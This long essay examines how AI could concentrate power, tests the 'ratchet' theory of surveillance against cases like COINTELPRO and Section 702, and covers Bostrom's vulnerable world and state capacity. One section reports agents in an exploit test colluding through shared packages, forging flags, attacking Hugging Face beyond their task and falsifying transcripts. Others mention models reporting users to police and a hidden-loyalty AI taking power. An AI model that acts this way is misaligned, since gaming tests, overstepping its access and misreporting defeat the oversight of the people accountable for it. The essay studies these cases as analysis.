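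In more recent experiments and survey research, which Xu presented at Rutgers in 2022, surveillance by software and surveillance by people both discouraged political participation. But software intrudes less on people's lives, so governments can expand it without much resistance. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that digital surveillance also makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but that this effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of breaking rules. People may get used to AI surveillance in the same way, though probably less easily if the system, unlike most cameras today, acted on everything it saw.

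### Who could still refuse

Rulers with AI still need people to build the chips, repair the power lines and guard the data centres, because robots can't yet do most of this work. A strike by electricians could cause such a ruler as much trouble as the general strike caused Kapp. Many countries also depend on foreigners, because Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

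I think this objection is right about the next few years and weaker after that.

How many people rulers need matters as well as whether they need any. A few thousand engineers and guards are much easier to pay well and watch closely than a million soldiers, as the table of hospitals and cash suggests. But each of them would be harder to replace, so a small group that stuck together could demand a lot.

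Citizens will have AI as well. It can help them challenge a fine, search leaked documents or organise a protest, and social media has already helped protest movements in many countries. But Xu points out that the internet raised similar hopes, and that two decades later dictatorships had not collapsed in large numbers. Better software for citizens also doesn't cancel out a government's weapons, police records and legal power to give orders to the companies that run most people's AI. Citizens can get around those orders by running an open-weight model on a laptop, but that won't protect them from a drone attack.

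Elites may do more to check each other. If the army, the police and several companies each have capable AI from different suppliers, anyone planning a coup has to beat the others. This makes exclusive access the most important of the three risk factors, because the other elites can't resist someone whose AI is far ahead of theirs. But elites who check each other don't necessarily protect anyone else, just as medieval barons restrained their kings and still kept serfs.

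The AI itself might not cooperate either. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a leader attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. An AI system with its own goals could then take power. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it wouldn't reassure anyone else. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the check that human officials provided. AI might even be a better check than the policemen at Józefów were, provided that nobody could secretly train it to stop refusing.

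### When the ruler is a company

The argument can apply to companies as well as governments. Drago and Laine expect the leading AI companies to become "the new rentiers", collecting money from every business that replaces its workers with AI. Companies also used to need many people who could refuse to cooperate, including their own staff. Engineers who object to a project can resign or go to the newspapers, but this threatens a company less if AI does its engineering.

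Companies are also well placed for two of the three risk factors. They train the models, so their staff have the best chance to insert a secret loyalty, and they have the newest models before anyone else. They don't have an army, but that matters less if the state's army runs on their software.

The risk of hidden loyalties in AI gives people who fear concentrated power a reason to want a stronger state in one respect. A government that can't examine the AI it buys has to take the company's word that the model isn't secretly loyal to anyone. To check, it needs skilled engineers of its own, and few governments have many of them. A government could go further and take over the company, but whoever ran the government would then have the exclusive access that made the company dangerous. Inspectors need expertise and a legal right to examine the model, but they don't need the power to decide whom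 it obeys.

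## What past expansions of surveillance show

Anyone who wants to give a government new powers over AI has to guess whether it will ever hand them back. The economic historian Robert Higgs thought governments usually hand back only some. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he studied how the American federal government grew through the wars and depressions of the twentieth century, and he found a pattern that he compared to a ratchet:

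1. A crisis makes people demand that the government act, and it takes on new powers.
2. Officials, companies and voters come to depend on those powers, and people who have lived under them stop finding them strange.
3. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of the powers but keeps the rest.
4. So after each crisis the government is larger than it would have been without one.

The government was growing in quiet years too, so its being bigger after a war than before doesn't prove Higgs right. Nobody can observe how large it would have been without the war. It would count against him if surveillance powers often disappeared once a crisis ended or grew just as fast without one, or if a country ended up with stricter limits than it had before. It is also possible that the powers that survive are the ones that work. In that case his pattern would hold, but there would be no reason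 to regret it.

### Writs of assistance

From 1755, British customs officers in Massachusetts could use writs of assistance against smugglers, some of whom were trading with the French as Britain and France went to war. A writ let an officer search any house, shop or ship for smuggled goods without evidence against the owner, and it stayed in force until six months after the king's death. When George II died in 1760, Boston merchants hired the lawyer James Otis to oppose new writs. As Eddington, Anthony and colleagues recount in *From Writs to Wires* (2026), Otis called them the "worst instrument of arbitrary power". He lost the case, and in 1767 Parliament confirmed the officers' right to use the writs.

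Americans got rid of writs of assistance by leaving the British Empire. The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and to describe the place officers will search. This change took 36 years and a war, but it left Americans with a stricter limit on searches than they had before the first writ, so search powers shrank overall rather than ratcheting up. Canada didn't have a revolution, and its police could use writs of assistance to look for drugs until 1985.

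### The FBI and the Church Committee

The FBI started COINTELPRO in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. The Cold War prompted the programme, and the Soviet Union had recruited spies through the party. Over the next fifteen years the FBI extended the programme to civil rights leaders, black nationalists, students who opposed the Vietnam War, and the Ku Klux Klan. Headquarters approved more than 2,300 operations. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people sacked. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The best case for the programme is its campaign against the Klan, whose members were murdering people and had little to fear from local sheriffs.

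J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended COINTELPRO in April 1971, a month after activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and posted the files to newspapers. No judge or legislator had stopped the programme. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that FBI headquarters had over 500,000 domestic intelligence files and that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters in twenty years.

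Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, 22 years after COINTELPRO began. Under FISA, to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, agencies normally must show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. New guidelines had already barred the FBI from investigating political groups without specific facts suggesting violence. Its domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976. These limits also reversed an earlier expansion of surveillance, at least until 2001.

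The Church Committee's findings about telegrams support Higgs more strongly and are more relevant to AI. During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship had more than 10,000 staff, many of whom read letters and telegrams going abroad. It closed within months of Japan's surrender. But the Army asked the three main telegraph companies to keep handing over copies of international telegrams, and they did so for thirty years, until senators began asking questions in 1975. In the 1960s the companies switched to magnetic tape, which let the NSA search the messages by computer for particular names. Reading the mail ended quickly because it took thousands of clerks, whereas collecting telegrams took little more than a courier.

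### Phone records

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Section 215 of the act let the FBI get a court order for any records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Previously, the FBI could get such orders only for records about suspected foreign agents, and only from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. The NSA began collecting almost every American's phone records in 2001 on the president's authority alone. From 2006 the surveillance court allowed this under Section 215, accepting the government's argument that all the records were relevant because some of them would turn out to be. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

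The public learned about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013 from Edward Snowden's documents. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. At best, they had helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that the programme was unlawful and should end. Its defenders replied that it also had value, like insurance, in showing that a foreign plot had no American connections, which is true but could be said of almost any surveillance.

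In June 2015 Congress left phone records with the phone companies and made the government ask for specific numbers. The NSA gave up this version of the program in 2019. In March 2020 Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired, and the law went back to its narrower wording from before the September 11 attacks. The government lost the power completely, but it took almost twenty years. By contrast, Congress made fourteen of the act's sixteen temporary surveillance powers permanent in 2006. Agencies can also now buy some kinds of records from data brokers, so losing the legal power to demand them matters less than it would have in 2001.

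### Section 702

After 2001 the NSA also intercepted some of Americans' international calls and emails without court orders. *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2005. Congress later made a version of the surveillance legal, first in a temporary law in 2007 and then in Section 702 of FISA in 2008.

Under Section 702, the government asks the court once a year to approve the categories of intelligence it wants and its procedures for collecting, keeping and searching messages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court doesn't approve each target, so officials can pick any foreigner they reasonably believe to be abroad and likely to have such intelligence, and make American phone and internet companies hand over that person's messages. In 2025 the government had about 600 targets under FISA's individual court orders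 and 349,823 under Section 702, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The approved categories used to be foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Congress widened the law in 2024, and in April 2025 the court added drug trafficking.

The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it still gets many of their messages. If a target in Istanbul emails his sister in Ohio, the NSA collects the email, and FBI agents may later be able to search for the sister by name or email address without a warrant. Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages that mentioned a target's address, even if neither the sender nor the recipient was a target. Even Masnick and Cushing, who write for Techdirt and dislike Section 702, welcome the NSA's decision to stop, which was a small reversal.

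The FBI's searches were the worst problem. *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) reports that in 2022 the court found the FBI had run about 278,000 improper searches for information about Americans. One cause was that some FBI databases included the Section 702 messages in every search unless the agent opted out. In a 2026 Senate speech titled *FISA*, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long opposed these searches, said officials had looked for Black Lives Matter protesters, campaign donors and a state judge who had complained about police abuses.

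The FBI changed its search system so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American and banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. The FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, still 94% below the 2022 level. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that widespread improper searching had stopped.

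Some of the searches that stopped were probably useful. FBI staff told the inspector general that they were put off by the paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that PCLOB found the FBI following the new rules 98.5% of the time but worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper searches. Wyden has the opposite worry, saying that "sensitive" searches, which can cover politicians and journalists, more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI won't explain why.

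The figures may also be too low. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that on 17 March 2026 the court let the programme run for another year but objected to filtering tools used by the FBI, NSA and other agencies. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, says such tools let analysts pull out Americans' messages without following the rules on searches, so the official counts for 2025 are incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's account makes one FBI tool sound more innocent, describing it as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search. Still, it is hard to say whether an agent has searched for an American if she looks up the man in Istanbul, as she is allowed to, and then filters the results to show only the people he writes to in Ohio.

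AI will make improper surveillance harder to count. Software can read the whole database and list the twenty most worrying people without searching for anyone by name. If the rules apply only to searches for particular people, the software could expose as many Americans as the 278,000 improper searches did, and the official count of improper searches would still be zero.

### The lapse in June 2026

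In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years. After short extensions, it expired on 12 June 2026, though Congress never decided that the surveillance was a bad idea. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Masnick and Cushing blame the lapse on Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill.

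The surveillance also didn't stop, because by law orders already in force continue until they expire, and the court had issued a one-year approval in March. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, and companies that refuse to help can still be held in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, which it could hardly get for 350,000 people. Two Republican committee chairmen have already asked the government to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

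In November the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore the law. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before January, when Democrats take over both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Democrats who support the law were slow to say whether they would back that plan. But one of them, Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act before January because he expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups oppose adding renewal to the defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that negotiators hadn't settled the question by 18 November, and the law remained lapsed in early December.

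The main dispute is whether agents should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans. The House rejected a warrant requirement in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Opponents of the requirement argue that agents search early in an investigation, before they have probable cause. Marquis suggests a compromise in which agents could search freely but would need a court order to read the results. The government says that more than 60% of items in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on Section 702. That figure shows how often analysts use the data, but not how much they would miss without it. Still, PCLOB, which found little value in the phone records, has consistently found Section 702 valuable.

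### The Stasi

Watching a whole country closely used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had about 91,000 full-time employees and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million. That is about one employee for every 180 people. At the same ratio, the United States today would need about 1.9 million employees, not counting informers.

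The staff of East Germany's Stasi nearly doubled during the 1970s, when relations with West Germany were improving, so crises don't explain its growth very well. It grew partly because better relations brought more visitors to watch. Nobody curbed the Stasi for forty years. It then collapsed within a few months, as crowds occupied its offices in December 1989 and January 1990 and the government dissolved it.

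Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch measured the lasting damage done by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or discontented, the researchers compared only neighbouring counties on either side of a border between East German districts. Each district office ran its own recruitment, and some recruited much more heavily than others. After reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted strangers and public institutions less, earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed.

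The study assumes that the neighbouring counties would otherwise have been much alike, which is plausible but hard to prove. It is also unclear how far its findings would apply to AI. The Stasi's informers were colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses, so people who lived among them have good reason not to trust their neighbours. Software that reads messages doesn't create that kind of suspicion, but it could still make people distrust the government and the companies that carry their messages.

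### Britain's identity cards

Britain introduced identity cards in the first month of the Second World War, for conscription, rationing and security. By 1950, the identity register was being used by 39 government agencies, and the police often asked to see people's cards. That December a policeman stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his card. The High Court upheld Willcock's conviction in 1951, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for demanding cards routinely in peacetime and thought the practice turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. Winston Churchill's government abolished the cards in February 1952, nearly seven years after the war.

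A small part of the system survived because the health service had used the wartime register to number its patients. Parliament brought identity cards back in 2006, but the public rejected them again, and the next government repealed the law and had the register's hard drives shredded. In 2025 ministers announced a digital identity scheme.

### Does the ratchet hold?

| Power | Started | Main correction | Years | What led to it |
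|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writs of assistance in Massachusetts | 1755 | 1791 | 36 | A revolution |
| Identity cards in Britain | 1939 | 1952 | 12 | A motorist's refusal and a change of government |
| Collection of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | A Senate investigation |
| The Stasi | 1950 | 1990 | 40 | A revolution |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1978 | 22 | A burglary, then a Senate investigation |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2015 | 14 | A leak |
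| FBI searches under Section 702 | 2008 | 2024 | 16 | Court findings and an expiry date |

In most of these cases the surveillance power ended or shrank a great deal, and twice Americans got stricter limits on surveillance than before. The cases therefore refute the ratchet if it means that governments never give a surveillance power back. They fit a weaker claim much better, that correction comes but takes one to four decades, which is little help to the people who live under the power in the meantime.

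Higgs's claim, though, was about the size of government as a whole. The government lost its bulk phone records programme in 2015, but its Section 702 targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 350,000 in 2025. A country can abolish individual surveillance programmes and still end up with more surveillance overall. Some of that growth probably has nothing to do with crises, because the agencies have more to collect as more foreigners use American email and cloud services.

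These cases are also a biased sample. They are known because somebody exposed them. Programmes that are still secret are missing, which makes correction look more common than it is. Scandals are easier to remember than powers that ended on time, such as those of the Office of Censorship, which closed when its job was done. Almost all the cases come from democracies, and in the only dictatorship among them, surveillance ended only after the regime fell.

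### Would AI make reversal harder?

Wartime mail censorship was expensive, so the government had a reason to end it as soon as it could. Software that reads everyone's messages might cost less than a single government building, so cost would give a government little reason to end it. A government may also keep the messages after it loses the power to collect them. The Stasi left about 111 kilometres of files, which were slow to search even for the people who wrote them. A government that stores messages today can search them again in ten years with much better software, for purposes nobody had in mind when it collected them.

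AI could also make surveillance abuses less likely to be exposed. Snowden was one of many people with access to the NSA's documents. An agency that runs on software needs fewer such people, so fewer can object. Some of the corrections also began with a crime, like the burglary in Pennsylvania. If Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier are right that AI will stop people from breaking bad laws, it may also stop them from exposing abuses this way.

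On the other hand, switching off software is much easier than dismissing 91,000 people, who will fight for their jobs. The FBI's searches fell so quickly partly because someone changed a default setting. Software can also record everything it does. The court could learn of 278,000 improper searches because the FBI's systems had logged them, whereas nobody knows exactly how many letters the Stasi read. The Justice Department now has up to 180 days to review each FBI search, and AI could review it the same day.

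Logs are probably the best reason to hope that AI could shorten the delay. But they contain only what their designers chose to record, and the use of the filtering tools seems to have gone unrecorded. Somebody outside the agency also has to be able to read the logs and tell the public what they show. In September, the government missed its 180-day deadline to publish the court's ruling on the filtering tools (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). The ruling was still secret in early December, so most Americans couldn't find out how the agencies had broken the law while Congress debated renewing it.

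## The argument that governing AI needs a stronger state

The history of surveillance gives people good reasons to refuse governments new powers. But governments aren't the only ones who can do harm with AI, and some writers think a state too weak to deal with everyone else is the bigger danger. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI in private hands can do grave harm.
2. Markets, liability and companies' promises won't prevent enough of it.
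3. A weak state will fail to prevent the harm, or will overreact to it.
4. The state can get the powers it needs without gaining much power over private life.
5. So the state should become stronger in this area.

Someone might agree about the harm and distrust the companies but still oppose a stronger state because they doubt its new powers would stay narrow.

### What private AI has already done

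In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. But some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

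METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the flags. They wrongly assumed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to learn how the system worked. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for clues, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their task. A single agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments during its active periods. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

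The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it matters because no person planned it. Criminal law mostly works by threatening people who intend to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. The same abilities would be much more dangerous if someone used them to do harm deliberately, particularly given how fast AI now finds software flaws.

The evidence on biological weapons is more worrying but less direct. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a test of how well AI solves practical problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the expert virologists. Most experts in a survey hadn't expected a model to beat a top team until after 2030. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins such as ricin to get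 past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders.

Answering questions about a virus is still much easier than growing one. An attacker would need materials, equipment and skills that come from practice, and could fail or get caught trying to get any of these. So AI's ability to cause grave harm is well established for cyberattacks and plausible but unproven for biological ones.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

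Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if mass killing became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery.

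His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting more than a decade. He thinks the world is exposed because states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

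He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people, belongs to this last group. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, the world would still lose eight cities. Ordinary policing, which deters most people and catches some of the rest, is far from good enough to prevent this.

Bostrom therefore describes an extreme remedy, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload everything to the cloud. AI classifies the wearer's activity and alerts an officer if it looks suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total. He also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent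 prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

He doesn't endorse building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, and the argument as one reason for stronger policing to be weighed against other considerations. One is "turnkey totalitarianism", the danger that a later government will misuse a system intended only for emergencies. He also points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens, so stronger states might make war worse.

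Still, Bostrom's argument is troubling because it makes almost any loss of privacy look worthwhile if the danger is large enough. He thinks the system would have to exist before anyone knew it was needed, since it would take years to build. The danger is also hard to disprove, because nobody can show that the urn contains no black balls. Without some evidence of how likely a black ball is, anyone who accepts the reasoning will have to accept the freedom tag merely because a black ball is possible.

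A reply on LessWrong, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that faster invention might be safer. Suppose ten inventions remain, one of which is deadly and another its cure. If people make them one at a time in random order, the deadly one comes before the cure half the time. If they make them five at a time, both may arrive together, and that chance falls to about 28%. Cheap vaccines might then do more against engineered viruses than mass surveillance.

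The reply works only if every danger has a defence that helps as soon as someone invents it. But factories have to make vaccines and hospitals have to install software updates, which can take longer than an attack. The reply does show that Bostrom's choice between surveillance and ruin is too stark. He accepts much of this, since he suggests starting with measures such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely watched suppliers make all synthetic DNA. These would affect far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera.

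### Why companies might not do enough

Even a company that cares only about profit has reasons to be careful, because an accident could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the company could pay, as in Dean Ball's example of a company worth $800 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage. If the chance of such a disaster is one in a thousand each year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, and society would benefit from spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $800 million a year, and it has a financial reason to spend only up to that amount.

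A law could require AI companies to buy insurance, and insurers would then inspect them. This would probably help with medium-sized disasters, but insurers, like the companies themselves, couldn't cover $5 trillion in damage. Liability may be enough for harms that a company can afford to compensate.

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US government test models before release since 2024, and they credit these tests with finding weaknesses in their safeguards. But Google, which promised in 2024 to publish what its systems could do, released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a brief safety document and over a month before publishing a fuller one. Egan and colleagues also describe how openness can backfire. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, in tests that encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious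 misconduct to the police or journalists. The company was criticized, though other companies' models turned out to do the same. One developer's lawyers reportedly advised it against working with the government on tests for chemical and biological dangers, because the results might expose it to liability.

METR's investigation of the break-in shows the value and limits of voluntary cooperation. OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days and gave them more than a thousand full transcripts, and METR praised its openness. But OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says it reached its conclusions independently, but admits it made some judgment calls while trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators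 in.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, which doesn't depend on the airline's permission, and suggested a law requiring it after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. The present system is weak because a company with something terrible to hide would probably not invite METR to investigate.

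### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this justifies strong powers over AI companies. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a powerful technology whose effects will spread gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. To deal with catastrophic risks, they recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse.

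Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, and even this took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy. The techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals catch up with the best models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to keep adding restrictions, from chip controls to licences for new models to limits on publishing open-weight ones. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls would all fail at once.

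They would rather fix what attackers target. Governments could pay people to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders better. These measures work against both human and AI attackers, no matter who built the model.

History gives their view some support. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave way, and encryption now protects online banking. Tools that automatically find flaws in software are another good precedent. For years anyone has been able to download tools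 that search far faster than a person could, and defenders have gained a lot from them because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

That precedent is weaker now that AI is producing flaws faster than people can fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the change won't be smooth and that restricting access for a while might help. The main disagreement is about how useful a delay of a few months would be. If a model can break into hospital networks and open-weight models will catch up in four months, restricting it helps a hospital a great deal, but only if the hospital spends those months on repairs. So restriction is better seen as a complement to resilience than as an alternative, because it gives people time for repairs.

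Resilience also takes a state that can pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and warn thousands of hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor say the federal government isn't known for doing this well, and they blame decades of accumulating procedure and veto points. They think this makes restrictions tempting, since a president can impose them alone. Their argument against giving the state more power over AI companies is therefore also an argument for giving it more capacity.

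### What a weak state does

Samuel Hammond, who wrote *AI and Leviathan* for the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that people who care about liberty should fear a weak state as well as a strong one, partly for historical reasons. He argues that in the Middle Ages, liberty in the fuller sense belonged to great estates. A lord's liberty was his right to govern his lands and the people on them. Individual rights came later, when states grew strong enough to keep armies, collect taxes professionally and run courts that applied the same rules to everyone. He concludes that individual rights depended on "strong, centralized governments", though he calls this somewhat paradoxical.

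In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black pupils could attend a school that the state's governor had kept them out of. Without a strong federal government, their rights would not have been enforced. But fifteen years earlier the same government had interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. France's kings subdued their nobles without giving ordinary people many rights. A strong state was probably necessary for individual rights, but something else, such as courts or a parliament, had to make the state respect them.

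Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to everyone else, because companies adopt technology faster and constitutions restrain officials much more than employers or landlords. If software could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment would still let an accused person stay silent. American law forbids most employers to use lie detectors, but nobody could enforce that ban if the software needed only a secret recording of an employee's face.

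The third part of the series, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes what might happen if the American government hardly changes. AI tax advisers help rich people hide their income, and audits collapse. Courts drown in AI-written lawsuits, so people turn to private judges. Neighbourhoods buy drones and pool their doorbell cameras. By the 2040s only those who can afford guards travel much between cities, and the cities scan everybody who enters. As a precedent, it cites New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as people switched to apps such as Uber.

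The taxi example also shows a government recovering. In 2018 New York City capped new licences for app-based cars, then set minimum pay for their drivers. Hammond's scenario is a warning, and it assumes that officials will hardly respond for fifteen years. Its most useful point is that people under a weak state would still face surveillance from landlords, employers and gated neighbourhoods, and could do little about it except leave.

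A weak state can also overreact. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the United States approved no new reactors for more than thirty years. Egan and colleagues fear a similar reaction to AI. Hammond notes that in the year after the September 2001 attacks, people who drove because they were afraid to fly probably caused about 1,600 extra road deaths.

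Governments that know little about AI would still have plenty of power to act on it. By declaring a national emergency, an American president can activate more than 130 special powers that Congress has already enacted. In Michael Mann's terms, such a government has broad despotic power but weak infrastructural power. A president who can seize control of an industry but has no engineers to identify which model is dangerous is more likely to shut down the wrong model, or all of them.

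### What more capacity would look like

Egan and colleagues want the American government to develop awareness, agility and incident response. Awareness means knowing what the newest models can do before they are widely available. Agility means having plans and legal powers ready, so that officials don't spend two or three years writing a rule about a model that is obsolete by the time they finish. Incident response means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, which takes practice with the companies involved. The national plan for responding to cyberattacks went eight years without a substantive revision.

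The cost is small by government or industry standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, received between $10 million and $20 million in 2025. The report recommends $59.2 million a year, less than half a percent of American private investment in AI in 2024. Britain's equivalent was due to receive $88 million. Pay is a harder problem. The best-paid job in the relevant federal budget paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering up to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also criticizes federal pay and slow hiring. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* suggests ways to bring outside experts into government quickly during a crisis.

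Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the government also has to use AI itself. It warns that if adoption stays slow, the government could become too ineffective to deal with the problems AI causes, or could rush to adopt AI after a crisis, with little testing and perhaps only one supplier to choose from. The paper reports that private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts.

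Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that adoption sped up a lot between 2023 and 2025, but that a handful of large agencies still account for most of it. President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025 to cut waste and modernise government technology. The department also cut staff, and Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* concludes that the department reduced agencies' technical capacity and made employees more afraid to experiment.

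A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Forethought's paper *The AI Adoption Gap* that the government often works against the people, so making it more effective isn't purely good. He also thought that officials who depend on AI would be reluctant to regulate its suppliers, and that they lacked the will to regulate AI more than the skill. The author replied that both will and skill are necessary, and that having almost no government oversight of AI would be worse. She agreed that a government with a single supplier and no experts of its own would be easy to influence, which is a reason to hire experts before buying much software.

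### Libertarians for a capable state

Some people who usually want less government accept much of this. The economist Tyler Cowen named their view "state capacity libertarianism" in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020). State capacity libertarians think that markets work very well and need a strong state to protect them. Cowen distinguishes a strong state from a very large or tyrannical one. He blames many of America's failures on too much regulation and many others on a government that can't do things like ease traffic or improve schools. Hammond (2020), in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, traces the shift in his own views and the influence of Silicon Valley.

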